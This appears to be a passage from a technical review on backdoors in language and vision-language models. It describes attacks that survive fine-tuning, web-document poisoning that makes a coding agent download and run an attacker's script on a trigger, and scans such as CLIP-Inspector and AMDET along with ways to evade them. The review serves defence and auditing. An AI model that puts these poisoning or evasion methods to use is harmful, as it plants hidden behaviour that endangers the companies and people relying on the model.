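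Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also used gradients to make a backdoor last, but their attack, P-Trojan, adjusts the wording of the trigger. They tested three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the model refuse to answer when asked to judge whether a text is positive or negative. To simulate a user, they fine-tuned the models first on clean examples of this task, then on programming and mathematics problems. P-Trojan's ASR was still 99–100% afterwards. With an ordinary trigger made of rare words, ASR fell from 87% to 2% on one model and from 46% to zero on another.

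One measurement by Cui and colleagues fits the first-order account poorly. On the smallest model, the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary trigger. The ordinary trigger's ASR fell from 100% to 70% in the first round, and they describe its gradients as conflicting with clean training. But a cosine of 0.20 is positive, so the formula would predict that clean training slightly strengthens the backdoor. The formula may not apply directly, because they measured the gradients at the model's last layer of vectors, not at its weights.

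Cui and colleagues also varied how the user protected the model's old abilities while teaching it new tasks. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with P-Trojan.

| Second round of fine-tuning | ASR | Accuracy on the old task | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with old examples mixed in | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
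| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both precautions protected the backdoor along with the ability it was attached to. This is a problem for the warehouse company because the backdoor it has to fear is attached to naming obstacles, the ability it most needs the model to keep.

P-Trojan was less effective when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to software agents. On the 7B model with overlapping data, its ASR after SFT was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for the hardened one. The original results came from small models and short classification prompts, which may have made P-Trojan look more effective than it would be elsewhere. However, a model with both P-Trojan and the hardening method still had an ASR of 100% after SFT.

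### What a buyer might notice

The attack badly damaged the 30B model. The original solved 101 of the 300 software tasks, and after Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor, it solved 20. The developer's training did not repair the damage, and the finished agent solved 14. A buyer who compared the download with the published model would probably notice the drop. The damage also makes the 30B results less informative, since a backdoor might behave differently in an undamaged model.

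The smaller models showed no such loss of ability. The original 3B and 7B models solved none of the tasks, but after the attacker's training they solved 8 and 13, respectively. The customer-service agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned also did better than the model they started from, completing 39% of their tasks compared with 23%. So although a visible loss of ability is a reason to suspect a backdoor, finding no loss is weak evidence that a model is clean.

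Zhan and colleagues tested one trigger, one malicious command and one agent framework. Their attacker doesn't have the developer's data but knows the kind of task and the framework. A supplier of coding models could easily guess both, but the supplier of a general vision-language model would find it harder to guess that a customer will use it to list obstacles in a warehouse. None of the finished agents solved more than 9% of the tasks, and an agent worth selling might need far more training than these received.

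### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

The attacker in the study by Hu and colleagues controls much less, and can only publish documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them for pre-training. Zhang and colleagues had shown that such poisoning can persist through chatbot training, and Hu and colleagues asked whether it can make a finished agent run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

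The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model. One trigger is a string of rare characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type in an ordinary request. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts with the file path trigger produced the command.

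| Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

After the last stage, the 4B agent produced the command in 51% of individual attempts. Runs also varied widely around the averages, especially on the 1.7B model, where the final figure ranged from 24% to 84%.

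Clean SFT raised the attack's success rate here, whereas it removed most of the backdoor in the study by Zhan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pre-trained model doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once SFT teaches it that format, the model can act on what it learned earlier. A developer who tested the 1.7B model before SFT would have seen the attack work on about 3% of prompts and might have expected SFT to lower that figure.

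How the poisoned documents presented the backdoor made a large difference. In the runs above, the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software repair. When they instead showed conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the final rate on the 4B model was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response, but that those conversations never contradict a rule the model has learned as a fact.

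The rare string was a much weaker trigger, with a final rate of 10.5% on the 4B model. Neither trigger reduced the models' ability on clean inputs, so a buyer of the 30B coding model would not see a drop in performance that might alert them. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, the finished agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts when given 32 attempts.

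## Checking a fine-tuned model when the trigger is unknown

Researchers could measure attack success rates in these experiments because they knew the triggers, and in most cases they had planted the backdoors themselves. An integrator that doesn't know the trigger can't add it to test data to measure this rate. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that a backdoor may go undetected if no test meets the trigger's conditions.

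Clean accuracy is a poor way to check for a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that reveals its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, classifying news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. An integrator wouldn't notice a difference that small, and usually has no clean version to compare with.

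Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP classifiers for ten datasets, with and without backdoors. Average accuracy was 82.2% without a backdoor and 81.7–82.1% with three of the four attacks, according to the supplement to their paper, *CLIP-Inspector*. The fourth attack, SIBA, lowered accuracy to 75.9%, so it is the only attack an accuracy test might have exposed.

### How a small remaining rate adds up

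Fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor with a low success rate. In one of the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues trained, the rate was 7% after all the developer's training. If each exposure to the trigger has a chance p of setting off the backdoor, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one activation in n exposures is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a backdoor fires on 7% of exposures to its trigger, the chance that it fires at least once in 20 independent exposures is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 0.26%.

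Real exposures may not be independent. A warehouse robot that passes the same pallet jack 20 times sees nearly the same picture each time. A success rate of 7% is an average over many pictures, so the trigger may work often in some scenes and never in others. The table shows the effect of this variation for 20 exposures in one scene chosen at random.

| How the 7% average arises | Chance of at least one activation |
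|---|---|
| The trigger works 7% of the time in every scene | 77% |
| It works 14% of the time in half the scenes and never in the rest | 48% |
| It always works in 7% of scenes and never in the rest | 7% |

When exposures share a scene in this way, the chance can't be higher than the 77% for independent exposures. But an attacker who can move the label can try more than one scene. In the last row, trying 20 unrelated scenes brings the chance back to 77%, and once the attacker finds a scene that works, the backdoor works there every time. The average may also be wrong for a particular warehouse, where the lighting and camera angles could suit the trigger better or worse than those in the test pictures.

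### Scanning for image triggers

A model-level detector examines the model itself and needs no triggered inputs. Jindal and colleagues built one, CLIP-Inspector, for companies that pay a provider to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small network that adjusts the caption vectors to suit each picture. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network.

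The scan needs the model's weights, about 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a list of classes the attacker might have chosen. For each class c on the list, the software looks for one faint pattern δ that makes unrelated pictures look like that class. No pixel may change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The software minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

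where D is the set of pictures and l is the similarity between a picture and a class caption. The bracket is the lead of class c over its closest rival, so a low loss means that the pattern works well. After 32 steps, the software tests the pattern on other pictures and records its success rate and average loss.

Like InverTune, the scan assumes that a backdoor's target class is unusually easy to reach, so it gives each class a score,

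$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which the class differs from the average class. It standardises these scores in the same way and flags the model if any class is at least two standard deviations above the average. In one backdoored model, the pattern for the target class worked on 94.7% of pictures, 66 percentage points more than the pattern for any other class. In the clean model for the same dataset, the pattern for that class worked on only 7.5%.

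Jindal and colleagues scanned 50 models and classified 47 correctly, missing 2 of the 40 backdoored models and raising a false alarm on 1 of the 10 clean ones. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, because one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The real target was also always among the 50 candidate classes, which an integrator can't guarantee.

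Even if these rates are right, most alarms could be false. If 1% of 10,000 supplied models had a backdoor, the scan would flag 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. An alarm is therefore weak proof of an attack, though it is a good reason to investigate or to use another supplier's model.

An attacker who knows about the scan can train the backdoor to respond to the exact trigger but not to close copies. Jindal and colleagues tried this, and the scan still found the backdoor in 8 of 10 models. The training also lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%.

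Most of these backdoors were in the prompt network, but an integrator that starts from someone else's CLIP has more reason to worry about the image encoder. Jindal and colleagues also backdoored the encoder with three patterns, and the scan found all three. They didn't test triggers that are ordinary objects, such as the blue mug used against robot policies. The scan also needs a fixed list of answers, whereas the warehouse model answers in words. An integrator would have to adapt the method by comparing the probabilities of chosen object names, which Jindal and colleagues didn't test.

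### Scanning for text triggers

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scan called AMDET for triggers in captions or search queries. The scan examines only the text encoder, so it can't find a backdoor that responds to a printed label. AMDET would be more useful for a robot that uses CLIP to find whatever object a user names.

AMDET relies on a side effect of text backdoors. A text encoder produces a vector for each word or part of a word, and these vectors normally differ. When a trigger is present, the encoder concentrates on it, and the vectors become very similar to one another. The scan looks for an input that has this effect:

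1. The software inserts an adjustable vector v at the start of each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. Adjusting a vector is easier than searching through every possible word or phrase.
2. It changes v to make the word vectors in each prompt more alike, while moving the encoder's output away from its normal output and from the output of a related model that the user presumes is clean.
3. It checks whether v has these effects on nearly all of a set of test prompts.
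4. It makes small changes to v and examines how the loss responds. A planted backdoor usually lies at the bottom of a smooth bowl in the loss, while a clean model gives a more irregular shape.

The last step is necessary because some inputs also behave like triggers in OpenAI's clean CLIP, although nobody planted them. Without it, the scan would flag many clean models.

Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models. The scan found 91–92% of the backdoors in CLIP, 95–98% in LongCLIP (which accepts longer captions), and about 79% in SigLIP. They report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, instead of a false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, their figures imply false alarms on about 13% of clean CLIP and LongCLIP models and on none of the clean SigLIP models.

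The actual false-alarm rate for CLIP may be higher. In a smaller comparison with apparently the same settings, precision was 75.7% instead of about 87%. If that comparison also had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, its false-alarm rate was about 31%.

The scan takes less than six minutes on a gaming graphics card, but it also needs a related model presumed clean, which is harder to provide. OpenAI's original CLIP can serve for many CLIP variants, but an integrator using a supplier's own architecture may have no suitable model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also requires a trusted reference model. Its method can often identify part of a trigger phrase from the difference between that reference and a suspect language model, but an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

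### When to scan

Neither CLIP-Inspector nor AMDET reports results for a backdoored model later fine-tuned on clean data. In AMDET, only the clean models had been through ordinary fine-tuning. Their detection rates therefore apply to a model as the attacker delivers it.

A scan with CLIP-Inspector might find a backdoor even after fine-tuning has weakened it and made the attacker's trigger unreliable, because CLIP-Inspector builds its own trigger, which can work better than the attacker's. In the test against an attacker who knew about the scan, the attacker's trigger worked on 72% of ImageNet pictures and the reconstructed one on 99%.

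Scanning both before and after fine-tuning is probably safest. Most backdoors should be strongest before fine-tuning, but the Dormant Backdoor attack had a success rate below 1% until the user fine-tuned the model.

### One model, several uses

A backdoored model can also pass a test that uses it in the wrong way. The table shows the attack success rates (%) that Xiang and colleagues measured for their reproduced CLIP backdoors in three uses of the model.

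| Backdoor | Classification with captions | Image–text retrieval | Classifier on image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98 | 0.01 | 99.96 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 99.94 | 0.01 | 99.92 |
| Contrastive poisoning (Carlini and Terzis) | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Prompt-based BadCLIP (a separate attack with the same name) | 9.73 | 0.10 | 100 |

An integrator who tested only retrieval would have missed all four backdoors. One who tested only classification with captions would have missed the prompt-based attack, because a rate near 10% is what chance gives with ten classes. (The 100% for that attack needs some caution. It worked only with both the trigger and the attacker's own prompt, and fell to about 10% without either, so an ordinary classifier on the image features may be less exposed.)

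The near-zero retrieval rates also depend on how the search works. When Liang and colleagues searched with triggered queries, a model backdoored with BadCLIP still ranked the target first more than half the time after CleanCLIP fine-tuning. An integrator should therefore test the type of search its product will use.

Some backdoors can't appear in certain uses of a model. For example, a classifier that takes only images can't receive a text trigger. Xiang and colleagues mark such cases as not applicable and warn against reading them as evidence of safety.

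Xiang and colleagues also built BadTextTower, an attack that changes only the text encoder. When the rare string "xbtd" accompanied the word for a car, the model treated the text as a description of an aeroplane in 99.1% of tests on aeroplane pictures. The attack had almost no effect on tasks that involve only pictures. A company could therefore approve the model for recognising objects, then make the backdoor usable by adding text search. AMDET might also miss the backdoor, because it is designed to find triggers that work in any text, and Xiang and colleagues trained theirs to affect only one class. Neither paper tests AMDET on BadTextTower.

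A model that passes a backdoor test on one task may still have a backdoor that works on another, and fine-tuning the model doesn't make the test more reliable. Fine-tuning can nearly remove a backdoor's effect on retrieval but leave it working in classification, as happened with the BadNet attack.

### Planting a known backdoor

An integrator can measure an attack success rate if it plants its own backdoor in a copy of the supplied model, applies the fine-tuning it plans to use, and tests how often the backdoor still works. Most of the persistence experiments on robots and software agents follow these steps, but they study attacks and defences in general. Using the steps to check a company's own fine-tuning recipe is an inference from that work, not an established procedure.

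For the warehouse company, the test could work as follows:

1. Engineers choose a label and photograph pallet jacks with and without it. They train a copy of the model to call a pallet jack a floor marking when the label is visible and to answer correctly otherwise.
2. They check that the backdoor works reliably and that clean accuracy is normal.
3. They fine-tune the copy exactly as they plan to fine-tune the product, with the same data, trainable weights, learning rate and number of steps. The data must not include the label.
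4. They measure how often the label makes the pallet jack disappear from the list of obstacles, using scenes that the model has not seen in training.
5. They repeat the measurement on a copy that had no planted backdoor, because a label can sometimes confuse a normal model too.

If the backdoor never activates in 200 test scenes, the true activation rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one activation in 20 independent exposures is 26%. Showing that the rate is below 0.26% would take about 1,170 scenes without an activation.

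The company should also measure the rate at several points in training and after later updates, because some backdoors fade and return. The backdoor's features can remain even when the rate is low, as *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses similar logic for a different problem. It mislabels a few training examples before training, then checks whether small changes to those inputs can reverse what the model learned. The planted examples provide a known answer to test the training against.

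### Planted backdoors as a remedy

Other researchers remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one whose trigger they know. Huang and colleagues tested this on software agents. They planted one backdoor to stand for the attacker's, added a second with a known trigger, and then trained the agents to behave normally when the known trigger appeared. Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments, and the later training removed it in almost all the others.

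*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) offers a possible reason why this works. The study measured how different triggers changed the internal activations of language models trained to obey harmful requests when triggered. The changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same type, and 0.6–0.8 for some pairs of different types. Removing one backdoor may therefore disturb another that changes activations in a similar way. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tries to strengthen this effect by pulling several planted backdoors together before removing them.

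These results give some reason to think that a planted backdoor can stand in for a hidden one, especially if both have the same purpose. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's purpose but not the trigger. The warehouse company could make a reasonable guess at this purpose, since hiding obstacles is the attack it most needs to prevent.

However, the match is imperfect. When Huang and colleagues put several backdoors into one model and trained away one of them, all but 8 of the 60 others fell below a 5% success rate. That training also included a known trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, so removing a planted backdoor on purpose may affect hidden ones more than the company's normal training would.

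The work also shows that planting a backdoor can weaken or redirect a hidden one. The test copy therefore no longer represents the product, and the company should discard it.

### What the planted test can and cannot show

The test is most informative when the planted backdoor survives, because the company then knows it can't rely on its fine-tuning recipe to remove even that kind of backdoor. If the backdoor disappears, the company has learned only that the recipe removes that one backdoor, planted in that way.

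Different backdoors can respond differently to the same training. In a control experiment in the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector*, fine-tuning on clean data alone reduced SIBA's success rate from 66.3% to 8.3%, but the prompt-based BadCLIP's only from 99.0% to 85.2%. A company that had planted SIBA as a test would have been far too optimistic about BadCLIP. It could reduce this risk by planting several backdoors in separate copies of the model, with different triggers and in different parts of the model. It should also train some of these backdoors for much longer, since those trained only briefly may be easier to remove.

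The test can't show whether the recipe would remove a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. In the robot experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the same clean fine-tuning almost removed BadNet but hardly weakened INFUSE. A company that planted BadNet would have seen an encouraging result even if the supplied model contained INFUSE. The company could also plant INFUSE, which Fu and colleagues reproduced from its published description. That would extend the test to a known persistent attack, but an attacker could still use an unpublished one.
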